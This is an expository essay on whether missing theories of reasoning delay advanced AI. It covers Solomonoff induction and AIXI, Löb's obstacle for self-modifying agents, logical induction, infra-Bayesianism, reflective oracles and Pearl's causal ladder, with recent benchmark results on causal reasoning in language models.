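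Some uncomputable quantities are easier to approximate than others. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, showed that a standard version of Solomonoff's predictor is limit computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce estimates that converge on the right answer, though nobody can tell from the estimates how close they are. AIXI, by contrast, is not even limit computable, as Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI*. One reason is that AIXI must pick the best action, and if two actions are exactly equal in value, improving estimates may never settle which to choose. The same paper shows that an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem and is limit computable.

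Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle. It outperforms every agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t steps, but it needs about t × 2^l steps itself, so each additional bit doubles the time. With l = 100, the length of a dozen characters of text, 2^l is about 10^30. A supercomputer performing 10^18 operations per second would need 40,000 years to go through those programs once, at one operation each.

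Reasoning about mathematics has similar limits. Someone who checks more and more cases of a general statement without finding an exception should presumably approach certainty that it always holds. But Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no algorithm can even approximate a set of beliefs that always does this, is weakly coherent, and avoids extreme confidence in unproved statements, although people want all three properties in an ideal reasoner.

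### Worlds outside the hypotheses

Bayes' rule moves probability among the hypotheses a reasoner already has, so it can't help if all of them are false. Suppose a machine believes that a coin lands heads either 40% or 70% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. The coin is actually fair, and 100 tosses produce 50 heads. The odds in favour of 40% are then (0.4 × 0.6)^50 to (0.7 × 0.3)^50, or about 800 to 1. The machine has become almost certain of something false, and further tosses will make it more certain.

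Solomonoff's method does not fully avoid this trap, even though it includes every computable hypothesis. A reasoner that uses the method is not computable, so neither is a world that contains one. If two AIXI agents play a guessing game, each wrongly assumes that a computer program generates the other's moves, so the guarantee of fast learning no longer applies to either. Game theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem, because each player's beliefs need to contain at least a grain of truth about the other.

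Ordinary computers have a version of the same problem. A machine that takes a minute to choose a move can't use that minute to simulate an opponent that also takes a minute, particularly if the opponent is trying to simulate the machine. It has to rely on simpler models of its opponent, all of which may be false. This would matter a great deal during a take-off, when an AI system would often have to predict the behaviour of other systems about as capable as itself.

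AIXI also can't represent itself as part of the world. In Hutter's model, the agent and its environment are separate machines that exchange only actions and perceptions, and neither can reach the other's memory. A real computer's memory is part of the physical world and can be erased. Suppose a robot running AIXI considers pulling out one of its own circuit boards. AIXI's formula treats all the robot's later actions as chosen by the same perfect calculation, whatever happens to the hardware. The robot may learn that pulling out boards tends to precede low rewards, but it can't consider the hypothesis that the board is doing its thinking.

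### Trusting one's own proofs

People usually expect their opinion of a hard problem to improve with further thought. Standard probability theory can't describe this self-trust in mathematics, because a coherent reasoner has drawn every logical conclusion at the start and has no better-informed later self to defer to. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to the natural alternative of letting the machine rely on formal proof.

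Löb's theorem concerns formal systems powerful enough to describe their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true", it can already prove X. Suppose the system could prove that statement for every X, including "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem it could then prove 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove that everything it proves is true.

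Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) applied this to machines that build other machines. Consider an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, and that wants to build a faster successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It might reason as follows:

1. The successor will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever these axioms prove is true.
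3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can't prove the second step, because Löb's theorem rules out this kind of self-endorsement. It could check any particular proof the successor showed it. But the agent would build a more capable successor because it will find proofs the agent couldn't, and the agent has to approve those in advance.

The agent may be able to approve a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can often show that a weaker one is reliable. Each successor could then prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of what an intelligence explosion requires. The difficulty remains for finite machines, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

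Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, met the same obstacle in a model of an agent that often modifies itself but leaves most of its design unchanged. They found assumptions under which the agent could still justify minor changes. A machine-learning researcher discussing this line of work online doubted that an AI would need to prove its modifications safe, or that it could, and pointed out that every learning program already modifies itself. AI companies choose their next models by testing them. Because of the Löbian obstacle, the simplest kind of agent can't guarantee that its successor will be safe, but the obstacle doesn't prevent anyone from building a better machine.

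### "Deep insights" and the argument for delay

The idea that progress in AI depends on something like a better probability theory owes a lot to Yudkowsky's writing of 2008. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, published that December, he criticised researchers for trying to build AI without understanding intelligence, whether by programming in millions of common-sense facts, copying the brain or simulating evolution. He compared them to alchemists, who memorised what various acids did without realising they lacked chemistry. He conceded that copying the brain would eventually work, as would simulating evolution, though that might require a computer the size of the Moon.

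Four days later, in a list of his positions, Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is mostly about architecture and that "Architecture is mostly about deep insights". His example of a deep insight was the Bayes net, a diagram that records which facts depend directly on which others. A complete table of probabilities for 20 yes-or-no facts has 2^20 − 1 independent entries, or about a million. If each fact depends directly on at most two others, a Bayes net needs at most 20 × 4 = 80 numbers. The Bayes net turned probability theory from an ideal into something computers could use, which helps explain why someone might expect AI to need more ideas like it. Issawiki's *List of breakthroughs plausibly needed for AGI* later quoted the passage.

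The economist Robin Hanson replied that anyone who relies on future insights should ask how often they come and how many AI would need. Twenty insights that each made a system twice as effective would improve it about a millionfold, but he thought an AI would need something like sixty doublings to take over the world. Yudkowsky guessed that a self-improving AI would need two to six orders of magnitude of improvement, or roughly 7 to 20 doublings, to get from its critical point to advanced nanotechnology. If so, Hanson's twenty insights would be enough for that stage. Hanson saw little sign of such insights in AI research, where he found endless variations on a few old designs and systems that lacked knowledge.

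But Yudkowsky did not think a Singularity required deep insights. In the same list of positions, the default outcome is an unfriendly AI "built by researchers with shallow insights", which improves itself haphazardly until it can do so reliably. He wanted deep insight for building a friendly AI, one whose values would survive a billion successive modifications. Testing can't easily guarantee that. If each modification had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the AI's values, the chance of at least one failure over a billion modifications would be about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

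An argument for a delayed Singularity therefore has to add something to Yudkowsky's view. It can be put like this:

1. To bring about a Singularity, a machine must reason well about mathematics, about a world that contains itself and similar machines, and about its own successors.
2. Standard probability theory does not explain how a machine with limited computing power can do this.
3. A machine can reason well only if its design embodies a correct theory of how to reason.
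4. The missing theory will take decades to find.
5. Therefore a Singularity is decades away.

The gaps described above are good evidence for the second premise, and the fourth depends on how much of the missing theory researchers have since supplied. The third premise is weak. Mathematicians had sensible opinions about the Riemann hypothesis for generations without any theory of how confident to be in an unproved conjecture, and Claude helped to prove the hypothesis although nobody had built Claude around such a theory. Yudkowsky has argued that every process that succeeds at reasoning has an underlying Bayesian structure, however un-Bayesian it looks. Even if he is right, training could give a machine this structure without anyone having worked out the theory, as evolution would have done for brains.

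The third premise is more plausible if "reason well" means "reason in a way that its builders can guarantee", which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. But then it follows only that the theory must come before a Singularity with such a guarantee. A Singularity without that guarantee could come sooner.

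## How far have extensions of probability theory closed those gaps?

Researchers have closed several of these gaps in principle but none in practice. They can now describe mathematically how uncertain to be about an unproved theorem, how to act when every precise hypothesis is false, and how equally powerful agents could predict one another. But the general algorithms are far too slow to use, and some can't run on any computer. Most of the central ideas came from a small group of researchers, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), between 2013 and 2020.

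### Pricing mathematical claims in a market

The usual betting argument requires a reasoner to be safe from every bookmaker, which is too strict for a mathematician because a bookmaker who knows one extra logical fact can always win. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, still uses bets but requires only that no fast betting strategy can keep winning against the reasoner without limit.

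The reasoner's beliefs are prices in a market. Each day it sets a price for every mathematical statement, and at that price it must buy or sell shares that pay $1 if the statement is true. A price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems, as mathematicians might add machine-checked proofs to a public database.

The traders are computer programs that take the history of prices and produce orders. They must be efficient, meaning that a trader's running time on day n can't grow faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Since nobody knows yet which statements are true, a trader's net worth is calculated in every "world", which is any assignment of true and false consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. A logical inductor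 is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader has never had more than $5 at stake. From then on the trader gains 50 cents a day for certain, so it exploits the market.

Under the new standard, it would not be irrational to charge 95 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the Riemann hypothesis is true, even if a proof came out the next day, because the buyer would gain five cents only once. The seller would be irrational only if an efficient method could find such bargains repeatedly.

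Traders can profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose somebody has proved that at least one of two statements is true, though neither can be proved on its own. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for a total of $5 and hold a portfolio worth at least $10. A trader that can spot only this kind of inconsistency still helps correct the prices.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

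Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. It has to set safe prices for orders that themselves depend on the prices. For example, a statement can refer to its own price: "Today this statement costs less than 50 cents." If a trader buys whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells otherwise, the algorithm loses money at any price it sets. The definition therefore requires orders to vary continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must place no order at some price in between.

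With one statement and two traders, the calculation is easy. At a price of p dollars, the first trader wants 3 × (0.7 − p) shares and the second wants 0.3 − p, where a negative number means selling. The algorithm looks for a price that the following rule leaves unchanged:

new price = old price + total shares wanted, kept between 0 and 1.

The total is 2.4 − 4p, which is zero at p = 0.6. At 60 cents the first trader buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3, so the market breaks even whether or not the statement is true.

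With many statements, the prices are a point in a cube with one dimension per statement. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule mapping such a cube into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. At that point, for each statement, the traders as a group either want nothing, buy at $1 or sell at $0, and none of these can earn a profit.

The full algorithm must handle infinitely many traders. It brings in one more each day, gives later ones smaller stakes, and stops any trader from losing more than its budget. It then searches for prices close enough to the fixed point that the group can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, the group never gains more than $1 in total. If any trader could make unlimited profits, so could the group, because the other members' losses are limited, so no efficient trader can exploit these prices.

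### A trader that bets on the digits of π

Consider the statements "digit number A(n) of π is a 7", where A(n) is the Ackermann function with both inputs set to n. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth has more digits than the observable universe has atoms. Such statements are very hard to check, even though they are easy to write down. If no efficient method can predict these digits, each statement should get a probability of about 10%.

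Suppose the market keeps pricing them at 5 cents. A trader can exploit this as follows:

1. It looks at today's statement. It orders nothing if the price is 8 cents or more, a full share at 6 cents or less, and a fraction in between, such as half a share at 7 cents. This keeps its orders continuous.
2. It never holds more than one share in total whose outcome is still unknown, so it cuts or skips an order that would take it over this limit.
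3. When the deductive process settles a digit, the trader collects $1 or nothing and can buy again.

After 1,000 settled purchases, the trader has paid $50 and collected about $100. Its profit grows without limit while the amount at risk stays small. This can't happen with a logical inductor, so its prices can't keep returning to 5 cents. A similar trader that sells shares rules out prices that stay too high. Prices for new digits must therefore approach 10 cents, and each price moves to $0 or $1 only later, once that digit is known.

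The example also shows that the theorem guarantees little about any particular day. Once the trader has bet a full share on the fourth digit, it can't bet again until the deductive process has settled that digit, and no physical computer could settle it. The proof is still valid because the market has infinitely many days.

### What logical induction guarantees

The price of every statement converges to a limit. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and earn 20 cents each time. In the limit the prices are also coherent, with every theorem at $1.

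More usefully, a logical inductor can give true statements high probabilities before they are proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. For large enough n, a logical inductor gives a high probability by day n to "the output for input n will be 0, 1 or 2", however long the program would take to run. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

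Logical inductors are calibrated, but only in a limited sense. Among statements they give a probability near 80%, the proportion that are true approaches 80% if it converges, but it may not converge. Suppose one far digit of π determines whether statement 1 is true, another determines statements 2 to 11 together, another the next 100, another the next 1,000, and so on. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give every statement 50%. Yet if the group of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 statements are true, and the reasoner looks badly calibrated.

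Self-trust, the result most relevant to an intelligence explosion, means that the probability an inductor gives a statement today approaches the probability it expects to give later. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a statement more than 95%, it gives the statement at least 95% now. Löb's theorem stops a formal system from proving that everything it proves is true, but an inductor gets its confidence from experience. It becomes nearly certain that its axioms lead to no contradiction in proofs of any length that a computable formula can specify, though it never becomes certain that they are consistent in general.

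This doesn't solve the problem of an agent that must approve its successors in advance, because the theorem concerns the same algorithm with more time to think, and a redesigned successor may reason differently or have different goals. High confidence is also weaker than proof, since small risks add up over many modifications.

The guarantees do not cover speed. No algorithm can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of a given theorem, because such an algorithm could be used to decide whether any statement is provable, which is impossible. The guarantees also do not cover any fixed date, since a sequence of prices would still satisfy the criterion if its first million days were replaced with nonsense.

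The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical. It finds its prices by brute force, and to check them it must consider every combination of truth values for the statements being traded. A hundred unrelated statements have about 10^30 combinations. It also has no way to direct its computation toward a particular question. Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and compare them to Solomonoff's ideal predictor.

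To stay computable, logical induction gives up the requirement that checking more and more cases of a true general statement should bring certainty. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves a related limit. The language of arithmetic can't define a probability function that follows the truth about ordinary whole numbers, so no computer can calculate one. Such a definition would let arithmetic define its own truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible in the 1930s.

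Logical induction is still a standard reference after ten years. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to the question of how confident an agent should be in unproved statements. The question follows a discussion of FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate too, and therefore cannot act on strong evidence that falls short of proof.

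*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies a similar betting test to language models. It treats a model's probabilities as prices and measures how much a trader with limited abilities could be sure of winning. Suppose a model gives 70% to a claim and 40% to its negation. A trader who sells half a share of each receives 55 cents and pays out 50, whether or not the claim is true. The trader can also profit if the model gives different probabilities to two wordings of the same question. The paper proposes this test as a training objective as well as a measurement. The test needs only a finite list of claims whose logical relations are known, which makes it far more practical than logical induction but much less general.

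### Beliefs as sets of probabilities

Logical induction deals with a reasoner who hasn't worked out all the consequences of its beliefs, while infra-Bayesianism deals with one whose hypotheses are all false. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel presented infra-Bayesianism in 2020, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The theory builds on imprecise probability, an older field in which a belief can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent calculates each action's expected value under every distribution in the set and chooses the action with the highest worst-case value.

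Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows how this differs from ordinary probability. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and a winning bet pays $1.

| Bet | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value | Value by the worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
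| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Under the worst-case rule, a bet on red is better than a bet on black, and a bet on black or yellow is better than a bet on red or yellow. Many people make the same choices, but no single probability distribution justifies both. The first choice implies that the probability of black is below 1/3. The second implies that black or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, which puts black above 1/3. Under the worst-case rule, the values of bets don't have to add up. A bet on black alone is worth 0, and so is a bet on yellow alone, but a bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3.

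The same idea helps the machine that considered only a 40% and a 70% chance of heads for a fair coin, and became almost certain of 40%. That machine would pay 59 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on tails, and lose 9 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian machine could instead use the true hypothesis that the chance of heads is somewhere between 40% and 70%. By the worst-case rule, a ticket on heads is worth 40 cents and a ticket on tails 30, so the machine won't lose money on average by paying those prices. But it will refuse a ticket on heads at 45 cents, even though it is worth 50 on average.

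An agent like this can still act, even if the worst case is always a disaster, because it can hold many hypotheses of different widths, give each a weight, and apply the worst-case rule only within each one. Suppose it gives half its weight to "between 40% and 70%" and half to "anything could happen". A ticket on heads is then worth ½ × 40 + ½ × 0 = 20 cents. As experience supports the narrower hypothesis, the value rises towards 40 cents, so the agent ends up pessimistic only about what it can't learn.

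A harder problem is finding hypotheses that are both true and useful. The hypothesis that anything could happen can't be false, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do. A hypothesis narrow enough to guide a robot through a city may have to be almost as detailed as an ordinary model of the city, and almost as likely to be wrong.

Infra-Bayesianism is also meant for agents that are part of the world they reason about. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes its subject as an agent that does not, or cannot, consider the true environment possible when it starts learning. A computer inside the world is in this position because it can't hold a complete model of a world that includes itself. As adamShimi, a member of a forum for alignment researchers, explains in a summary, the theory also changes how beliefs are updated so that the agent keeps information it will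 need later. This makes the theory suitable for problems in which someone else has predicted the agent's choice and the prediction affects the payoff.

Recent work has moved towards learning and performance. A regret bound limits how much worse an agent does than the best policy it could have followed, and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) is about such bounds for agents that must be ready for the worst case. The title of *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) states its conclusion. One would hope for this advantage from agents designed around the worst case, but it doesn't imply better average performance, which most AI developers train for.

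### Randomising where a paradox would arise

When two agents try to predict each other, each prediction depends on the other. For example, if a program queries a perfect predictor about whether the program will output 1, and then does the opposite of what was predicted, either answer will be wrong.

In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. This one takes a program M and a number p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

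The contrary program can query the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 more than half the time, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The oracle is allowed to answer randomly at that threshold, so there is no contradiction. The paper proves that a single oracle can handle all such programs.

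This kind of circularity is common in games. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If either could predict the other's exact move, the other would want to change it. With a reflective oracle, each player can correctly believe that the other plays heads half the time, and neither can gain by changing strategy.

This solves the grain-of-truth problem, at least for ideal agents. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers all the environments that a program could simulate using a reflective oracle. A Bayesian agent that reasons about this class can itself be simulated with the oracle. The class therefore includes worlds that contain other agents of the same kind, and each agent gives the others' real behaviour some probability from the start. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary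 Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the solution to any computable game in which players take turns, even if they don't initially know the rules. It also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future choices.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses AIXI's other weakness, that it can't represent itself as part of the world. A variant named Self-AIXI predicts its own actions but models itself separately from its environment. The paper develops agents that make a single set of predictions about themselves and their environment, using either reflective oracles or a new construction called the reflective universal inductor.

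None of this produces a machine that anyone could build. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, as Solomonoff's predictor is, but there is still no way to tell when an answer is right. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their world, calls reflective oracles a very general solution to the grain-of-truth problem but warns of major limitations. One is that these agents have unlimited computing time, so they don't face the uncertainty about mathematics that logical induction was designed to handle.

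A similar method had already worked for truth. Tarski's theorem says that a language able to describe its own sentences can't define which of them are true, because it could then express "this sentence is false". Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the result as a "loophole" in the theorem. Their system follows this rule:

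if a < P(X) < b, then P("a < P(X) < b") = 1.

The system can thus be certain of its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not of their exact values. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 0.5". If P(G) were 0.3, the system would assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is less than 0.5. That statement is G itself, so P(G) would have to be 1. If P(G) were 0.7, the system would assign probability 0 to the same statement, so P(G) would have to be 0. Only 0.5 avoids a contradiction. The system then assigns probability 1 to P(G) being between 0.499 and 0.501, but probability 0.5 to P(G) being below 0.5.

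The proof establishes that suitable probabilities exist, but not that a computer could find them. Logical induction later handled the same kind of sentence with a computable algorithm. If each sentence in a series states that its own price will be below 80 cents on a certain day, a logical inductor's prices for those sentences approach 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on. *Bounded oracle induction*, a technical forum post, notes that the fixed-point theorem behind reflective oracles generalises Brouwer's, and that someone could have discovered logical induction by starting from the oracles.

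### Which gaps have closed?

In the table, "closed in principle" means that researchers have defined good reasoning and proved that some ideal reasoner satisfies the definition. None of the gaps is closed in practice, which would require a method that runs on real computers at a useful speed and still keeps the important guarantees.

| Gap | Best available answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible doubt about unproved statements | Logical induction | Closed in principle |
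| Predicting every computable sequence as well as Solomonoff's ideal does | Approximations only | No program can close it |
| Acting well when no precise hypothesis is true | Infra-Bayesianism | Partly closed in principle, if some broad hypothesis is true |
| Predicting agents of equal power | Reflective oracles | Closed in principle for ideal agents, open for agents with limited time |
| Representing oneself as part of the world | Infra-Bayesianism and embedded versions of AIXI | Partly closed in principle |
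| Trusting one's own later reasoning | Logical induction | Closed in principle for the same algorithm, open for a redesigned successor |
| Explaining why old evidence supports a new theory | No settled account | Open |
| Deciding what to think about | No general theory | Open |

The argument for a delayed Singularity rests on the assumption that the missing theory would take decades to find. Logical induction did take 66 years to arrive after Good wrote about the problem of logical omniscience, but few people worked on these problems for most of that time. Once a small group took them up, it produced most of the results in the table within seven years. Turning the ideal reasoners into usable methods has been slower. Logical induction is ten years old and still has no version that is both fast and general.

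AI might speed this up. So far its help has sometimes been modest. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) used OpenAI's Codex to organise the literature, edit the text and check derivations, but its author chose the research direction. Systems that can prove famous conjectures could do more, but much of the difficulty here is finding the right definition, which has to come before there is a conjecture to prove.

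No leading AI system is publicly known to use logical induction, infra-Bayesianism or reflective oracles. AI companies publish little about how they train their newest models, so outsiders can't rule out that one of them has borrowed an idea from these theories. But no AI system can be running the full logical induction algorithm on large problems, because the search for each day's prices would never finish in practice.

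## Which other missing ideas are said to stand in the way?

People have also said that AI lacks an understanding of cause and effect, the capacity for original ideas, lasting memory, and a model of how the world works. Algorithmic advances could probably fill most of these gaps. A theory of cause and effect already exists, and much of memory and planning seems to be an engineering problem. It is harder to judge what would give AI the capacity for original ideas, because nobody has described precisely what is missing.

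### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, invented the Bayes net, which Yudkowsky gave as his example of a deep insight. At the time, Pearl was sure that probability was enough to capture human reasoning. In Peterman's interview *Turing Award Winner*, he says he began to doubt this because experts always drew the arrows in these nets from causes to effects. Equations have no such direction, so a robot that knew only the equation linking air pressure to a barometer's reading might try to change tomorrow's weather by moving the needle.

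Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The first, seeing, means predicting one thing from another without interfering. The second, doing, means predicting what will happen if someone intervenes. The third, imagining, means working out what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

Suppose 200 patients have an illness, and half of them take a drug:

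| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 recovered (90%) | 64 of 80 recovered (80%) |
| Severe cases | 32 of 80 recovered (40%) | 6 of 20 recovered (30%) |
| All patients | 50 of 100 recovered (50%) | 70 of 100 recovered (70%) |

Someone who only watches will correctly predict that a patient on the drug is less likely to recover. But doctors gave the drug mainly to severe cases, so severity is a confounder, something that affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. To find out what the drug does, we have to ask what would happen if everyone took it. Half the patients are mild cases and half are severe, so

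recovery if everyone takes the drug = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

recovery if nobody does = 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%.

The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points, although it seemed to lower it by 20.

This calculation assumes that the severity came before the drug, which we can't tell from the table. If patients instead took the drug at random and the drug itself made many cases severe, the table could be exactly the same, but the drug would cut recovery from 70% to 50%. Data on a million more patients wouldn't tell us which explanation is right, since both predict the same proportions.

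Experiments settle that question but can leave the third level open. Suppose a proper experiment confirms the figures of 65% and 55%, and one patient took the drug and didn't recover. Would that patient have recovered without it? The answer is no if the drug cures 10% of all patients and prevents nobody from recovering, but yes if it cures 45% and prevents 35% from recovering. Both cases fit the experiment's results.

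*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that observations never determine the effects of every intervention without extra assumptions. Experiments can sometimes determine what would have happened if things had been different, for example in a world with no randomness. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that, for one family of systems, a description of fixed length is enough to answer every question about observations, but the information needed to predict the effects of interventions grows with the square of the number of variables. A system that learns only to predict observations may never acquire that information.

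### What Pearl has conceded

In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie argued that machine learning had not got beyond seeing. In one of the book's examples, two soldiers shoot a prisoner on their captain's signal. The prisoner would have died even if the first soldier had held fire, because the second would still have fired.

ChatGPT gave this answer after some prompting and explained it clearly. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), an interview by his co-author Mackenzie, Pearl said he'd had to reconsider his proof that observational data cannot answer causal questions. He had overlooked that the data might be text, which might already contain causal information. The restrictions of the ladder, he said, "do not hold anymore because the data is text".

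In the later interview with Peterman, Pearl defended the ladder itself. Language models don't break its rules, he argued, because they are trained on accounts by doctors and others who have already interpreted the raw data. So the theorem stands, but Pearl no longer concludes that it stops language models from answering causal questions.

He still doubts that language models alone will lead to AGI. He would test a model by giving it raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, letting it request experiments, and seeing whether it could work as a scientist without relying on articles from the internet. But he sees no obstacle to reaching AGI by combining language models with his mathematics of interventions and counterfactuals.

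The other way to get past the lowest level is to act, since an AI agent that learns by trial and error produces its own experimental data. Pearl told Mackenzie that this puts reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". He said a chess program can learn that one move works better than another, but can't infer anything about a third move it has never tried, or about the effect of combining two interventions. His view seems too pessimistic, since trained networks often handle situations that were not in their training data.

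### What a robust agent must know

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent makes nearly the best possible decision after any of a large set of changes to its environment, it must have learned the relevant causes, whatever its design. Anyone who can see such an agent's decisions can use them to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment.

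Here is a simple example of the reconstruction. An agent wins $1 if it correctly predicts whether there will be a storm. We tell it that someone will cause a storm with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of a storm is p, the total chance is q + (1 − q) × p, and the agent should switch its prediction from "no storm" to "storm" when this passes one half. If it switches at q = ¼, then ¼ + ¾ × p = ½, so p is ⅓. The agent's predictions also show us the direction of the arrows. A good agent will change its prediction if someone lowers the air pressure, but not if someone jams the barometer's needle at "low".

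Richens and Everitt's theorem supports Pearl's belief that general intelligence needs causal knowledge. But it also weakens the case that a theoretical breakthrough must come first, because engineers don't have to build in a causal model. If training produces a robust enough agent, that agent has learned one.

The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. Their proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as bets on the weather, though they expect it can be extended. Agents that make larger mistakes may lack some of the weaker causal links.

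### How well do language models reason about causes?

*METER* (2026) reports results on questions about short texts. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 82% of those on interventions and 73% of those on counterfactuals, compared with 93% and 91% for people. Among smaller models, going from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters raised the score on interventions by almost 50 points without any new theory.

Models have more room to improve on harder tests. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports on open-ended questions that require models to trace the consequences of a changed premise a long way. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 65, and models did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others.

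Some low scores may be due to bad tests. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) includes results from a benchmark of yes-or-no counterfactuals on which every GPT model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6, scored about 50%, the same as guessing. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier with no notion of cause, got 79%. Since a program can do well by picking up patterns in the questions, the benchmark probably doesn't measure causal reasoning. If it did, several years of progress would probably have raised the GPT models' scores.

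The best evidence on Pearl's own test comes from simulated worlds whose causes the model can't look up. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 solved 92% of the tasks in a version with six variables and no experiments, but it recovered the causal links poorly, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Part of this shortfall may be unavoidable, since observations alone often can't show which of two linked variables causes the other. But even strong agents still had trouble when they could run experiments. One major weakness was that agents stopped investigating too early, and making them check their conclusions for consistency helped.

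In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Shen (2026) let agents design their own experiments on a limited budget. In the simpler, linear worlds, agents often had enough data to identify the causes but failed to build an estimator from them in 80% of cases. In the nonlinear worlds, they failed in 68%. These failures are hard to blame on missing theory, because statisticians have known how to do this kind of estimation for decades.

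The models tested here are older than the strongest ones of December 2026. In real AI research, Claude Opus 5.5 already chooses experiments more efficiently than the best human attempts in the TasteVal test, though it has presumably read a great deal about machine learning. Pearl's calculus was a theoretical breakthrough, but it is decades old, and getting AI to use it reliably on raw data is an algorithmic problem.

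### Does a strong mind need ideas nobody has had?

*Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate between two researchers who had worked on uncertainty about mathematics, discusses a broader objection. One of them, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, argued that a strong mind needs a number of algorithmic ideas that people don't have. Evolution found them through an enormous search that tested each change to the brain over whole lifetimes, he argued, while AI researchers mostly get feedback from short tasks and small training runs. He concluded that without good evidence that AI companies already have the main ideas, we should spread our forecasts over many decades.

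His opponent, Abram Demski, argued from the trend in language models. GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary school child in 2018, and by 2024 Claude 3 Opus was roughly at graduate level. Demski said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at about human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it wouldn't be odd, because these models learn from text that people wrote. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as stated. But he pointed out that companies had since begun to train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and this training has no obvious limit at human level.

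Benson-Tilsen thought the ability to form one's own ideas was missing. A child works out what a chair is largely independently and later learns the word for it, while a language model mostly copies the concept from people. It also can't easily copy the way people find ideas, because mathematicians publish their proofs but rarely the false starts and small hunches that led to them.

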